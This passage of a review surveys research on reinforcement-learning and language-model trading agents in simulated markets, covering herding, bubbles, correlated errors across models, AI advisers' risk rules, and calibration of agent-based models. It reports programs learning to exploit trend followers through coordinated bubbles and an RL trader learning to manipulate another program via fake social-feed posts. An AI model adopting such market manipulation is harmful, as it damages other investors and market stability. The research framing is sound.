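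The planning programs overcame both without communicating. They bought together, drew in the trend followers and then sold together. They could also create a negative bubble, pushing the price below the share's value and buying back cheaply. Dou describes their strategies as "compounded" price triggers, and Goldstein says they resemble the triggers in the earlier experiment but are more complex.

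The programs created bubbles when trend following was strong, and the example suggests why. If trend followers buy only 1 unit after the first step, while arbitrageurs sell 2 because the share is overpriced, the price falls from 104 to 103. The speculators then sell at an average of 101, which is less than they paid. Arbitrageurs with enough money could therefore make the scheme unprofitable.

Planning made prices more volatile. In an example from Goldstein, the asset's value rises, the programs push the price well above the new value, and the price falls back to that value as they sell. Goldstein reports excess volatility and greater fragility but gives no figure for either, so the size of planning's effect is unclear even in the simulated market.

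A negative bubble is close to predatory trading, although nobody forces the trend followers to trade. The speculators sell first, others sell because the price has fallen, and the speculators buy back at a lower price. Stop-loss orders also trigger sales when the price falls, so programs that learned to exploit trend followers could probably learn to exploit traders with stop-loss orders too, if many of those orders had similar trigger prices.

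Goldstein considers such experiments quite credible as a guide to real markets, because a program, unlike a person, has no awareness of being in a laboratory. But the results also depend on how closely the simulated trend followers and arbitrageurs resemble real ones, because a program learns whatever is profitable in the market where it trains.

### Market makers with different goals

The speculators in these experiments all had the same goal, but Wang and colleagues, whose hostile market maker was described earlier, compared programs with different goals. They trained the programs with proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts a program's behaviour directly instead of keeping a table of values.

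Two programs at a time compete for customers' orders, which are more likely to go to the program with the better price. Each program receives the market price, the time, and its own cash and inventory, but no information about its rival. Program A learned to make a profit in a market where another program varied volatility and order flow. Program B learned to make a profit while competing with A. The hostile program learned to reduce its rival's profit.

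The researchers measured how often the two programs posted nearly the same prices, which they call the herding ratio, and how often both lost money at the same time.

| Pair of programs | Herding ratio | Share of time steps with joint losses | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.000 | 0.104 | 4.62 |
| A and the hostile program | 0.000 | 0.153 | 4.01 |
| Two copies of B | 0.467 | 0.121 | 4.24 |
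| B and the hostile program | 0.000 | 0.149 | 3.65 |

Only the two copies of B posted similar prices. The programs had no access to each other's prices, so this is synchronisation and not herding in the usual sense. The copies responded alike because they had learned the same behaviour. Their prices still differed about half the time, probably because customers' orders left them with different inventories. A and B had a herding ratio of zero, so having the same goal of making money was not enough to make two separately trained programs post the same prices.

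The two copies of B suffered joint losses only slightly more often than A and B did. Joint losses increased more when one program was hostile, from 0.104 when A was paired with B to 0.153 when A was paired with the hostile program. This may be because the hostile program narrowed the spread, which left both programs with less income to offset losses on their inventories. Results varied between runs, so some runs with the hostile program had fewer joint losses than some without it.

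The researchers also trained a program that could choose how to divide its weight between making its own profit and harming A. It settled on about 70 per cent for its own profit, though its reward penalised extreme choices. When the two competed, it earned more than A, and it harmed A less than the purely hostile program did. Its herding ratio was also zero.

The market price follows a random path whatever the programs do, so the experiment can show whether they behave alike, but not whether their similarity would make a crash worse. Wang and colleagues also suggest that they may have found no collusion because the programs could not manipulate the price.

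*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Zheng, 2026) compares programs trained to act as an arbitrageur, a manipulator or a small investor who follows the herd. In a pilot with hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies, periods of stress were most frequent but shortest for herd-followers, and least frequent but longest for manipulators. The arbitrageurs had the steadiest returns relative to risk, though their returns were more volatile. Zheng concludes that regulators should treat these types of trader differently instead of imposing uniform limits.

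The pilot provides little support for that conclusion, because recorded prices don't react to a program's orders. It may show how different rewards affect the way programs trade on a given series of prices, but not how such programs would change the market.

### Why the results differ

Q-learning produced runs on the mutual fund, attacks on the currency, restraint among informed speculators and, when combined with planning, bubbles. Whether learning traders are dangerous therefore depends at least as much on their rewards and the other traders in the market as on the learning method.

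| Experiment | How traders affect one another | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues | Each redemption costs those who stay | Synchronised redemptions |
| Yang | An attack succeeds only if enough join | Synchronised attacks |
| Dou and colleagues, without planning | Each purchase raises the price for the others | Restraint, with neither joint selling nor predation |
| Dou, with planning | Trend followers react to price changes | Joint trading that exploits trend followers |
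| Wang and colleagues | Programs compete for customers | Synchronised prices, but only between copies |
| Zheng | Programs cannot affect recorded prices | No test of either behaviour |

Programs learned to leave or attack together when an action became more rewarding as others took it. Using the same algorithm was not enough to cause this, since the informed speculators also shared an algorithm but learned to trade less. Giving the programs different information weakened synchronisation in the mutual fund, and training them separately prevented it among the market makers. A market where many firms use copies of one program and see the same data would have neither protection.

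To exploit other traders, the speculators needed targets with predictable orders, a price they could move, and a way to value profits several steps ahead. Only the planning experiment provided all three. But it had no leveraged funds or margin calls, so none of the six experiments tested whether a program can learn to profit from a forced sale. Adding a leveraged fund to that experiment would test this directly. The speculators might learn to push the price down until the fund had to sell, or they might learn to buy from the fund if they expected the price to recover.

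## Experiments and simulations with language-model traders

A reinforcement-learning trader learns its behaviour in the market where it trades, or in a simulation of it. A language model brings habits from its general training, and many investors may use the same few models. Traders that share a model won't necessarily act alike, since thirty copies of R1 made different choices about whether to leave a simulated mutual fund. If they do act alike, the effect on the market depends on whether they are right and whether anything forces them to sell.

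### Do language models follow the crowd?

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, reran a herding experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino published in 2009. The original participants were 32 professionals from financial institutions in London. In each round, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and eight traders act one after another. Each trader has a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, sees the earlier trades, and can buy, sell or do nothing. A market maker adjusts the price after each trade.

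Participants say in advance what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one. Anyone who would buy in both cases, or sell in both, is ignoring the signal, and the researchers call this cascade trading.

Hansen and Lee, of the Federal Reserve, gave the task to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. They used two main versions of the game, both based on Avery and Zemsky's theory. When the news is certain, everyone knows that the asset's value has changed, and traders should always follow their own signals. When the news is uncertain, the market maker believes there is only a 15 per cent chance that the value has changed and barely moves the price, so following the crowd is sometimes most profitable.

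| Share of decisions | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Certain news: fully followed own signal | 46% | 61% |
| Certain news: cascade trading | 19% | 9% |
| Uncertain news: fully followed own signal | 51% | 97% |
| Uncertain news: cascade trading | 12% | 0% |

In most of the remaining decisions, the trader would act on one signal but not the other, or would not trade at all.

In their few cascades, the models traded against the crowd rather than herding with it. In one round, the price had fallen to about 15.5 after one purchase and four sales. An agent considering a bad signal reasoned that the asset still had a 30 per cent chance of being worth 100, so it was a bargain with an expected value of 30. If the agent had also taken the earlier trades into account, it would have valued the asset at only about 7. In nearly two thirds of decisions, the models valued the asset from their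 own signal alone.

Hansen and Lee see the results as an early sign that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles. But the models avoided herding largely because they overlooked what other traders were doing, and a firm that tunes its program for profit may correct this. With uncertain news, following the crowd would have paid in 37 per cent of decisions, and the models never did it. When Hansen and Lee told the models each time following the crowd was the best choice, the models herded in 47 per cent of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of play money. No firm can give its program such perfect advice, but training it for profit would also push it towards herding.

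Opinions may also influence models more than trades do. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on language-model traders, describes a study called Fin-Bias in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their instructions.

### The same mistake in every copy

One of Hansen and Lee's tests is good evidence that copies of one model can act alike without watching one another, a danger the researchers set aside. In the original game, a white signal is good and a blue one is bad. When the researchers used red for good and green for bad, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, buying on bad signals and selling on good ones, so a shared error synchronised the copies' trades. The newer Claude 3.7 coped well with the unusual colours, which suggests that better models may avoid this particular error.

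Giving the copies different personas barely changed their trading decisions. Hansen and Lee told some agents that they were professional traders, some that they were robo-advisers, and some that they were ordinary people driven partly by greed and fear. The agents' explanations showed that they had ignored these personas. A firm that gives each client's agent a different persona may therefore gain little diversity in how the agents trade.

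Models from different companies can also trade alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 market situations. They removed the part of each model's orders that the gap between price and value could explain, then tested whether the rest was correlated across models. More capable models were more strongly correlated, while having the same developer made no clear difference. Averaging across any number of models would remove only about half of the remaining variation, so by the effective-number formula, a large group of such models behaves like about two independent ones.

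The link with capability is less certain than the paper's statistical tests suggest. Seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent. The shared variation is also not all error, because the situations differed in volatility and recent price trends, and a good trader may respond to both.

Ross and colleagues then put copies of one model into a simulated market for a single asset, together with noise traders. The asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. The larger the share of language models among the traders, the more closely the price followed the value. The copies acted alike, which kept the price closer to the value because they were right about what the asset was worth.

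The result reversed when every agent read the same false commentary. In each round, eight comments claimed that the agents' estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Every order had pushed the price towards the asset's value when the commentary was harmless, but with the false commentary only 42 per cent of orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so, compared with 54 per cent from the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

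This was a harsh test because all the commentary the agents saw agreed, whereas real traders read sources that contradict one another.

### Bubbles in simulated markets

Language models trading with one another have produced bubbles in some markets but not in others. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 agents, in which optimistic beliefs spread and became self-fulfilling, creating bubbles. Its prices also had fat tails and clustered volatility. The survey also reports that in Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), agents with similar prompts traded in correlated ways. The TwinMarket result looks like herding because beliefs passed from agent to agent, whereas Lopez-Lira's agents could have traded alike because their instructions were similar.

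*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) finds that language-model traders have many of the biases documented in human investors. It suggests that regulators could require prompts that correct these biases, but such prompts may not always work, since personas did not change behaviour in Hansen and Lee's game.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), by contrast, found that language models generally traded close to the asset's true value in a type of experiment where human participants tend to produce bubbles and crashes. As Hansen and Lee note, those agents knew the expected dividends and the interest rate, so they could calculate the value directly. Bubbles may be more likely when agents cannot do this and rely on one another's opinions. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that markets with language-model traders can behave in many different ways, and that it is hard to know whether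 a bubble will form.

The more accurate traders also ended with portfolios that were closer in value to one another than human participants' were, which suggests that their strategies varied less. If they had shared a mistaken estimate of the asset's value, few of them would have traded against it.

A learning trader can also profit by influencing other traders. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which a reinforcement-learning trader controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social feed. The trader learned to manipulate another program that traded on the feed's sentiment, and the trader's profit rose by about 50 per cent. Like the planning speculators' bubbles, this was not predatory trading, because nobody was forced to sell.

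Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for the trades that cause extreme events. They ran TwinMarket with ten agents, using five language models in turn, and studied runs in which volatility passed a danger threshold. They then replayed each run many times, replacing different combinations of trades with safe ones. They scored each trade by the average amount it added to the final risk. This is its Shapley value, a measure economists use to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members.

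A few trades caused most of the risk. Removing the ten with the highest scores, out of about 270, reduced the final risk by between 51 and 78 per cent, depending on the model, while removing ten random trades changed it by less than 10 per cent. The risk also came disproportionately from a small group of agents, and in one example the riskiest agent had instructions to trade for the short term.

Tang and colleagues also conclude that agents tend to raise or lower risk together, but their evidence for this is weak because the synchronisation scores they measured are close to what chance alone would produce. The score is 1 if all the agents push risk in the same direction and 0 if their effects cancel out exactly. The TwinMarket runs scored between 0.25 and 0.35 on average. Ten independent agents would usually score above 0, because random effects rarely cancel out exactly. Their average score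 would be about 0.25 if each agent raised or lowered risk by the same amount at random, and about 0.32 if the sizes of their effects followed a normal distribution.

### A market of AI advisers

Most of these experiments have few agents or only one asset. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a much larger system, in which AI advisers manage the savings of many ordinary investors. The market contains 20 large American stocks, with returns resampled from 1990 to 2022, and clients can also hold cash. The advisers follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli bases the correlation between their views partly on the measurements by Ross and colleagues.

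An adviser's view of a stock has a part common to all language models, a part specific to its model provider and a part specific to the client. The client's part makes up 40 per cent of the variance. Of the rest, 48 per cent is common to all models. Providers' market shares come from chatbot usage in September 2026, when the largest had 80.5 per cent, so two random clients have the same provider with probability 0.66. The correlation between their views is therefore

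0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49

and the effective number of independent investors is at most 1/0.49, or about two, however many clients there are. Even if every client used a different provider, it would be only 3.5.

The client's 40 per cent, which Kohli assumes rather than measures, is the least certain number here. Elsewhere in the paper, this share ranges from 20 to 90 per cent, which would give an effective number between about 1.5 and 12 with today's providers.

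The advisers also share rules for limiting risk. Half of the clients have a volatility target, so the adviser sells when recent price swings get too large. Thirty per cent have a loss limit, so the adviser halves a client's holdings once the client has lost 15 per cent. The advisers check these rules every day and trade immediately. Clients also consult them more often after large market moves.

Kohli measures the danger by calculating how far the advisers' own trading pushes the market down in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods.

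| Advisers' share of the market | Fall caused by their trading |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.62% |
| 5% | 1.41% |
| 15% | 2.16% |

The falls grow more slowly than adoption, largely because the model assumes that price impact grows with the square root of the amount traded. The comparison with older robo-advisers, which had the same views but reviewed each client only once a month, on staggered dates, is more informative. The always-on advisers caused falls between 1.5 and 1.9 times as large, though the estimates are rather imprecise. Average volatility barely changed, from 19.5 per cent a year without always-on advisers to 19.7 per cent when they held 15 per cent of the market, so a regulator who watched only volatility would miss the danger.

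Concentrating clients among fewer providers did not make the falls larger. If all the advisers come to prefer one stock, they buy it and sell others, so individual stocks become crowded but the market as a whole hardly moves. Risk rules, by contrast, make advisers sell all their stocks at once.

Concentration did matter when one provider's model became too pessimistic. A five-day error by the largest provider pushed the market down by up to 1.05 per cent. The same error by one of ten equally large providers pushed it down 0.19 per cent. When every provider made the error, the market fell about 1.2 or 1.3 per cent, whether or not the providers were concentrated.

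Kohli also replayed the returns from seven past crises with the advisers added. In the 2020 pandemic crash, the 20 stocks fell 39.7 per cent. Advisers with a tenth of the market would have deepened that fall by 8.6 percentage points. In the 2008 crisis, they would have made the final low 1.5 points shallower, because they sold early in the long decline and bought back as volatility eased. The advisers therefore seem most dangerous in sudden crashes.

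The figure for 2020 is quite speculative. The recorded returns already reflect sales by real funds with similar risk rules, so the replay may count some of the same selling twice. The replay also has no other investors who might buy shares that the advisers had made cheap. Instead, the advisers' price impact fades at a fixed rate.

### Remedies for synchronised risk rules

Kohli tested several remedies in a market where the advisers held 5 per cent. Kohli ran simulations with and without each remedy, using the same underlying returns, clients and views.

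| Remedy | Change in the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Divide clients among ten equal providers | 0% |
| Add strong random noise to each adviser's views | +12% |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| Vary the risk rules between clients | −52% |
| Limit the advisers' share of trading | −35% |
| Combine the last three | −63% |

The limit on trading takes effect when the advisers' trades reach 20 per cent of normal daily volume, and then caps them at 10 per cent. It applied on about 15 per cent of days when used alone, but on fewer than 1 per cent when combined with staggered rules and slower trades, because the advisers then rarely traded enough to trigger it. The combination had no measurable cost to clients. In the 2020 replay, the combination cut the extra fall from 8.6 to 2.5 percentage points, but the margin of error was 2.6 points, so its benefit in such a crash is uncertain.

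The best remedy depends on the risk rule. When all the advisers had volatility targets, varying the targets and related settings reduced the worst falls by 65 per cent, while trading more slowly reduced them by 19 per cent. Most of the volatility came from outside news, so the advisers all still saw it when they traded more slowly. When they all had loss limits, slower trading reduced the worst falls by 34 per cent, while varying the limits had little effect because clients with different portfolios already reached them at different times.

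Spreading trades over several days may work less well in a real market than in Kohli's simulation. Kohli acknowledges that other traders might anticipate the advisers' sales, but the simulation does not include such traders. A five-day sale gives predators time to notice it and sell first. Varying the risk rules avoids this drawback and makes it harder to predict when a large group of clients will sell.

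### Similar ways of reading the market

Kohli's results suggest that regulators should worry more about shared risk rules than about shared models. Qiu and Han (2026) argue in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* that similarity in how traders process information can itself cause crashes, even if their forecasts usually differ.

The traders in Qiu and Han's model forecast the next return in two stages. They first turn raw data, such as prices and order flow, into a set of features (the "representation"). They then calculate the forecast as a weighted sum of these features. Learning changes the weights quickly and the representation slowly.

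Suppose two programs track price trends and volatility but not how much other traders have borrowed. One gives more weight to trends and the other to volatility, so their forecasts often differ. When heavily indebted traders are about to start selling, both programs miss the warning. Comparing their forecasts in calm markets would not reveal that both lack information about borrowing.

Qiu and Han designed a factorial experiment to test the idea. Traders' representations, risk aversion and learning rates can each be similar or diverse, and the experiment covers all eight combinations. Average risk aversion and the average learning rate are the same in every combination. If crashes are more common with similar representations whatever the other two settings, then differences in risk aversion or learning rates cannot explain the result.

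Another experiment compares two groups of traders. The average disagreement between members' forecasts is the same in both groups, to within 5 per cent, but one group has similar representations and the other has diverse ones. Qiu and Han expect the groups to behave alike in a calm market, but the group with similar representations to sell together after a series of large shocks. This is a good test because it separates the effect of interpreting the market in the same way from the effect of agreeing about the next return.

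They also plan control simulations to rule out other explanations. One keeps liquidity constant, so that the market maker's response to stress cannot by itself cause a crash. Another gives traders the same data but very different representations, to check whether shared data alone can cause the effect.

However, the paper reports no results from any of these simulations. Its claim about crashes is a hypothesis, although its policy section describes part of that hypothesis as a finding. What it does derive is a limit on how much two traders' forecasts can differ:

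forecast difference ≤ C₁ × difference in weights + C₂ × difference in representations

C₁ and C₂ are positive constants. Traders with similar representations and similar weights must therefore make similar forecasts. But the formula applies to both calm and stressed markets, so it does not show the central claim that disagreement shrinks in a crisis.

### What separates the two accounts

Much of the disagreement comes from the number of assets. Qiu and Han have one risky asset, so traders who share a pessimistic forecast can only reduce their holdings of it. Kohli's advisers can switch to another stock. If ten advisers each move $5 from stock A to stock B, they sell $50 of A and buy $50 of B, so there is no net selling across the market. If A were the only stock, they would sell $50 of it and hold cash.

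Real investors may switch stocks after news about one company, but sell everything after news about a war or recession. Kohli's test with a pessimistic provider shows that concentration can deepen a market-wide fall when a shared error makes advisers sell stocks in general. The danger from shared models therefore depends on how often they make that kind of error.

Kohli keeps the correlation between advisers' views the same in calm and turbulent markets, while Qiu and Han expect similar traders to disagree less in a crisis. Nagaraj and Lee assume in their model that agents defer to one another more under stress, but they note that no experiment has tested this.

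Different formulas for price impact do not seem to explain the disagreement. When Kohli made price impact proportional to the amount traded, concentration still did not make the worst falls larger.

Shared risk signals could be part of the cause of any crashes in Qiu and Han's simulations. In every version of the experiment, all the traders use the same estimate of volatility. Varying their risk aversion changes how strongly they respond to that estimate, but they still all see it rise at the same moment. Kohli blames this kind of synchronisation for market-wide selling. A version in which traders estimated volatility in different ways would help to separate the effect of the shared estimate from other causes.

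Researchers could test the disputed assumptions by giving real trading agents the same market situations, some calm and some from past crises. They would record how much of its money each agent would put into shares overall, and which shares it would choose. If the overall amounts became more alike in the crises, even without shared risk rules, that would support Qiu and Han. If the agents were alike only in which shares they chose, Kohli's explanation would look stronger. The correlation that Kohli takes from Ross and colleagues cannot settle this, because the agents in that study traded only one asset.

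Live trading data would provide a better test if firms recorded whether each order came from a forecast or a risk rule. Kohli shows that firms could protect clients' privacy by reporting only their combined trades, with random noise added. With 100,000 clients, the noise would change the estimated effective number of independent traders by only about 0.2 per cent. In simulations, an index based partly on the advisers' total trading explained 56 per cent of the variation in later falls, while provider concentration explained essentially none. But a total that mixes forecast-based and rule-based orders cannot show why the agents sold. None of the studies reviewed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* has even applied standard measures of herding to agents in live markets.

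## What simulated markets can and cannot show

Because there is so little evidence from live markets, most claims about learning traders rest on simulations. A simulated crash shows that one combination of traders, rules and starting conditions is enough to produce one. Other combinations might also produce one, and the real market may not match any of them.

### Different causes, similar prices

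*Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* (Axtell and Farmer, 2025) lists clustered volatility among the phenomena that agent-based models have helped to explain. But the models explain it in at least two ways. In the Santa Fe stock market, which Brian Arthur and colleagues described in 1997, traders learn whether to forecast from dividends or from recent prices, and volatility rises when more money follows price trends. In Thurner and colleagues' leverage model, nobody follows trends, and volatility clusters because funds borrow. Finding clustered volatility in real prices therefore does not show which mechanism caused it. This matters to regulators because a limit on borrowing addresses only the second mechanism.

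Platt (2019), in *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods*, points out that a very large number of models with widely varying rules of behaviour reproduce about the same number of stylised facts.

Modellers reply that stylised facts are only a minimum standard, and that finer measurements can separate good models from bad ones. Axtell and Farmer cite a 2014 extension of the leverage model by Poledna and colleagues, which matched how volatility fades after a spike much better than GARCH, the standard statistical model of volatility. But GARCH describes volatility without explaining it, so beating it does not rule out trend following as the cause. Records of individual trades would be more useful, because if leverage is the cause, the funds that sell in a crash should be the ones near their borrowing limits.

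### Estimating what nobody can observe

Even a model with the right mechanism needs numbers. Researchers can look up some of them, such as a fund's debt, but not how quickly traders abandon a losing strategy. The usual solution is the method of simulated moments. The researcher picks a few statistics of real prices, called moments, runs the model with trial parameters, and measures how far the simulated statistics are from the real ones:

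distance = (real − simulated)ᵀ W (real − simulated)

W is a table of weights. In the simplest case, the distance is a weighted sum of squared gaps. The researcher then searches for the parameters that make this distance smallest.

Suppose a real share has a daily volatility of 2 per cent and a clustering score of 0.3. The model gives 1.5 and 0.2 with weak trend following, and 1.9 and 0.1 with strong trend following. If both squared gaps have a weight of 1, the distances are 0.26 and 0.05, so strong trend following fits better. If clustering has a weight of 100, the distances are 1.25 and 4.01, so weak trend following fits better. Researchers normally give more weight to statistics they can measure precisely, but they still have to choose the statistics. The method also produces a single best estimate, without showing how many other values would fit almost as well.

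Bayesian estimation instead assigns a probability to every combination of parameters. Platt compared it with simulated moments and two newer distance measures. He generated artificial data from parameters he had chosen and checked whether each method could recover those parameters.

| Artificial data | True values | Simulated moments | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk: volatility before and after a sudden change | 0.10 and 0.20 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.17 and 0.28 |
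| Brock–Hommes model: one group's trend following and bias | 0.90 and 0.20 | 0.74 and 0.19 | 0.75 and 0.21 |

Simulated moments failed badly on the random walk, probably because each moment averages over the whole series, blurring calm and turbulent periods together. This is a serious weakness for studying crashes. The two methods did about equally well on the Brock–Hommes model, a 1998 model of a market in which traders switch between strategies. Bayesian estimation came closest in most tests, though not when the Brock–Hommes model had four unknown parameters.

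Platt also tried Bayesian estimation on a model of the British housing market with about 100 parameters, of which he treated 19 as unknown. The estimates for 11 of them were off by at most 15 per cent of the range he searched, but five were off by more than 35 per cent. These tests were easier than estimating from real data, because the model Platt fitted was the same one that had produced the data.

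Newer methods of simulation-based inference use neural networks. In neural posterior estimation, the researcher simulates price series from thousands of parameter settings and trains a network to infer from a series which settings probably produced it. Neural ratio estimation trains a network to tell true pairs of settings and series from mismatched ones. *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* (Dyer, Cannon and colleagues, 2022) tested both on the Brock–Hommes model against the Bayesian method that Platt had favoured. With 10,000 simulations, the networks had errors of 0.48 and 0.24 on a standard measure of distance from the correct answer, while the older method had an error of 0.69 with 150,000 simulations. The comparison did not include simulated moments.

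Better methods cannot extract information that the data lack. In another of Dyer and colleagues' tests, the 100 observations were consistent with many values for how strongly two groups of traders followed trends, so even the correct answer was a wide range. The networks also depend on the simulator that generated their training data. Zhang, Li and Tang (2026), in *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models*, warn that a trained network can become inaccurate when new data come from a different process. Real prices always do, because no simulator matches the market exactly. Zhang and colleagues tested four ways of adapting a trained network, and none was consistently the most accurate.

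Computing demands still limit which estimation methods researchers use in practice. *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model* (2022) uses the method of simulated moments despite acknowledging the criticisms of it, because Bayesian estimation would have needed too much computation.

### Switching a feedback off

A result is built in if it follows directly from one of the modeller's assumptions, and emergent if it arises from the traders' interaction. One way to tell them apart is to switch off the supposed cause and rerun the model.

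Researchers can change part of a simulated market and see what happens. When Arthur and colleagues overrode the traders' learning in the Santa Fe market and gave them a correct understanding of dividends, the price stayed close to the share's value. With learning switched on, volatility came in clusters. The traders' rules didn't include clustering, so this is good evidence that learning caused it in that market. Thurner and colleagues banned borrowing, and Anand and colleagues made defaults less costly to see whether simulated investors would stop fleeing a sound fund.

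Qiu and Han's planned simulations show why such tests are necessary. In their model, price impact rises with the market maker's inventory, I:

price impact = λ₀ × [1 + αI² / (1 + βI²)]

The model assumes that joint selling hits prices harder, because price impact rises with inventory. If α and β are both 0.01, impact is 1.5 times its normal level, λ₀, when the inventory is 10, and it approaches twice that level as the inventory grows. Another equation pulls every program's way of reading the market towards a common standard, so a simulation could not show that AI systems converge by themselves. The planned control with constant liquidity would remove the first assumption, and setting the pull to zero would remove the second.

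Modellers can reasonably build in behaviour that researchers have observed, such as market makers withdrawing under stress, but it is a mistake to present that assumption as a finding. Even a successful switch-off test identifies a cause only within one model. Banning leverage ended clustered volatility in Thurner and colleagues' simulated market, but leverage made almost no difference to clustering in the order-book model described earlier.

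### Practice and partners

Traders in Anand and colleagues' mutual fund model train for 500,000 rounds, which would take about 2,000 years at one decision per trading day but about 21 trading days at one per second. A program that posts prices every second could therefore learn from live trading, but one that decides once a day whether to withdraw from a failing fund could not.

A firm can avoid this problem by using a simulator that imitates crises well, or a language model, which can trade without any practice in the market.

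Programs that train together adapt to one another, whereas rival firms would train theirs separately and perhaps with different algorithms. Few experiments test how much this difference matters. Wang and colleagues' market makers matched prices only when they were copies of one another, but all of them used the same learning algorithm. Ross and colleagues compared language models from several developers and found that the models' orders were still correlated.

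*Agent-based modeling at central banks* (Borsos, Carro and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which banks can choose between targeting a fixed leverage and maximising their expected utility. The market still went through cycles, but they were smaller than when every bank targeted leverage. Traders that use the same algorithm can also behave differently. The Santa Fe traders all learned in the same way, yet they tended to specialise as either trend followers or value investors. Experiments with copies trained together probably overstate how alike independently built programs would be, but they may describe traders who buy their programs from a single vendor quite well.

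### Replays without a reaction

A replay of recorded prices leaves out the effect of the agent's own orders, an error that can be small for one trader and large for a crowd. Axtell and Farmer give a formula for price impact that fits many kinds of markets surprisingly well:

price change = K × σ × √(Q / V)

Q is the size of the order, V is the trading volume, σ is volatility over the same period, and K is a constant of roughly 1. If daily volatility is 2 per cent, selling 1 per cent of a day's volume lowers the price by about 0.2 per cent. If 25 firms do the same, they sell a quarter of the day's volume and lower the price by about 1 per cent, but each firm's replay shows no fall.

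Researchers can add the formula to a replay, as Kohli did with the simulated advisers. But the formula describes average price changes in orderly markets, so it probably understates how far prices fall when buyers are cancelling their orders.

Some tests omit even simpler corrections. Xia and colleagues examined 80 studies in which agents' trades had measurable results. Only 47 reported trading costs, and 50 reported separating the data by date so that the agent was not tested on the period it had learned from. Forty-eight reported controlling for survivorship bias, which arises when a test leaves out companies that no longer exist, such as those that went bankrupt.

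### Memory and wording

Language models tested on past markets may also remember what happened next. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a study, *The Memorization Problem*, in which models recalled exact index levels from before their training cutoff (the date their training data end) but none from after it. Telling the models not to use this knowledge did not help, and they could work out hidden company names and dates from small clues. In another study, *Profit Mirage*, the risk-adjusted returns of language-model traders fell by 51 to 62 per cent after the cutoff.

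Replaying past crashes could make AI traders look safer than they are. A model that has memorised the recovery from the March 2020 crash may buy during a replay of it and appear to steady the market, but it would have no such memory in a new crash.

Memory does not explain all of the models' performance. The ChronoGPT-Instruct models, each trained on text published up to a given year, had a risk-adjusted return of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two ordinary models. This suggests that more than half of the ordinary models' apparent skill was genuine. Simulated markets with invented assets also prevent models from relying on remembered prices, but models can still use what they have learned about economics. Some copies of R1, for example, recognised the theoretical game behind Anand and colleagues' mutual fund.

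Wording can affect agents' decisions as much as memory can. The same survey describes an experiment in which a rival changed how market data were presented but not the numbers, and the agent's pricing shifted. In Hansen and Lee's herding game, changing the colours made one model trade the wrong way every time. Agents also do not reliably repeat a decision when they receive identical inputs.

Simulation results can depend on how the agents' instructions are worded. Researchers can deal with much of this problem by repeating the experiment with several wordings and reporting the spread of results. Sensitivity to wording is also partly a finding about real markets, because agents there will have instructions too.

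### Traders who learn from the last crash

Paulin and colleagues modelled their traders on records of the 2010 Flash Crash. Firms that lost money that day had good reason to rewrite their programs, so the simulated traders may not represent today's market. New rules can also make a simulation out of date, because traders may learn to exploit them. Kohli's test of slower selling, for instance, included no such traders.

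Modellers have responded by letting the simulated traders adapt as well, in one case with impressive results. Around the turn of the century, the American securities regulator ordered the Nasdaq stock exchange to quote prices in cents instead of eighths and sixteenths of a dollar. To predict the effects, Nasdaq commissioned a detailed evolutionary model of its own market, calibrated to its private data. According to Axtell and Farmer, most of the model's predictions came true.

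Predictions made before the event are much stronger evidence than a good fit to old prices. But the evidence that these predictions came true is a later account co-written by one of the model's builders. And because the change affected everyday trading, their success does not show that a similar model could predict how traders would behave in a crash.

### The case for using them

The best argument for agent-based models is that news alone explains large price moves poorly. Axtell and Farmer cite a study of the 100 largest daily moves in the S&P 500 between 1946 and 1987, which found that only about a third coincided with real news from outside the market. On the worst day, 19 October 1987, prices fell by more than 20 per cent, and the next day's *New York Times* attributed the fall to worries about the dollar and the deficit. A model in which traders amplify one another's sales can at least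 produce a crash like this one.

Axtell and Farmer also report that Franke and Westerhoff's model of traders switching strategies fits volatility substantially better than GARCH does. They think models of systemic risk are close to practical use, and see agent-based models mainly as a complement to conventional economics. Both build such models themselves, but they are fairly frank about the difficulties. Forecasting requires a starting position for every simulated trader, and the necessary data usually do not exist. If the modeller invents positions that are inconsistent with each other, the first steps of the simulation are taken up with correcting them and the forecasts are poor. Researchers are nonetheless building larger forecasting models. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) uses both of the neural methods to estimate the parameters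 of a model of the wider economy.

Central banks already use agent-based models in policy work. Borsos and colleagues, who work at several of these banks, list the uses that the banks have disclosed:

| Central bank | Use |
|---|---|
| European Central Bank | Identifying institutions whose failure would spread |
| Bank of England | Assessing risks from buy-to-let housing |
| Hungary | Testing limits on mortgages, and bank liquidity under stress |
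| Canada | Studying lockdowns and supply problems during the pandemic |
| Spain | Estimating how losses would spread between banks |

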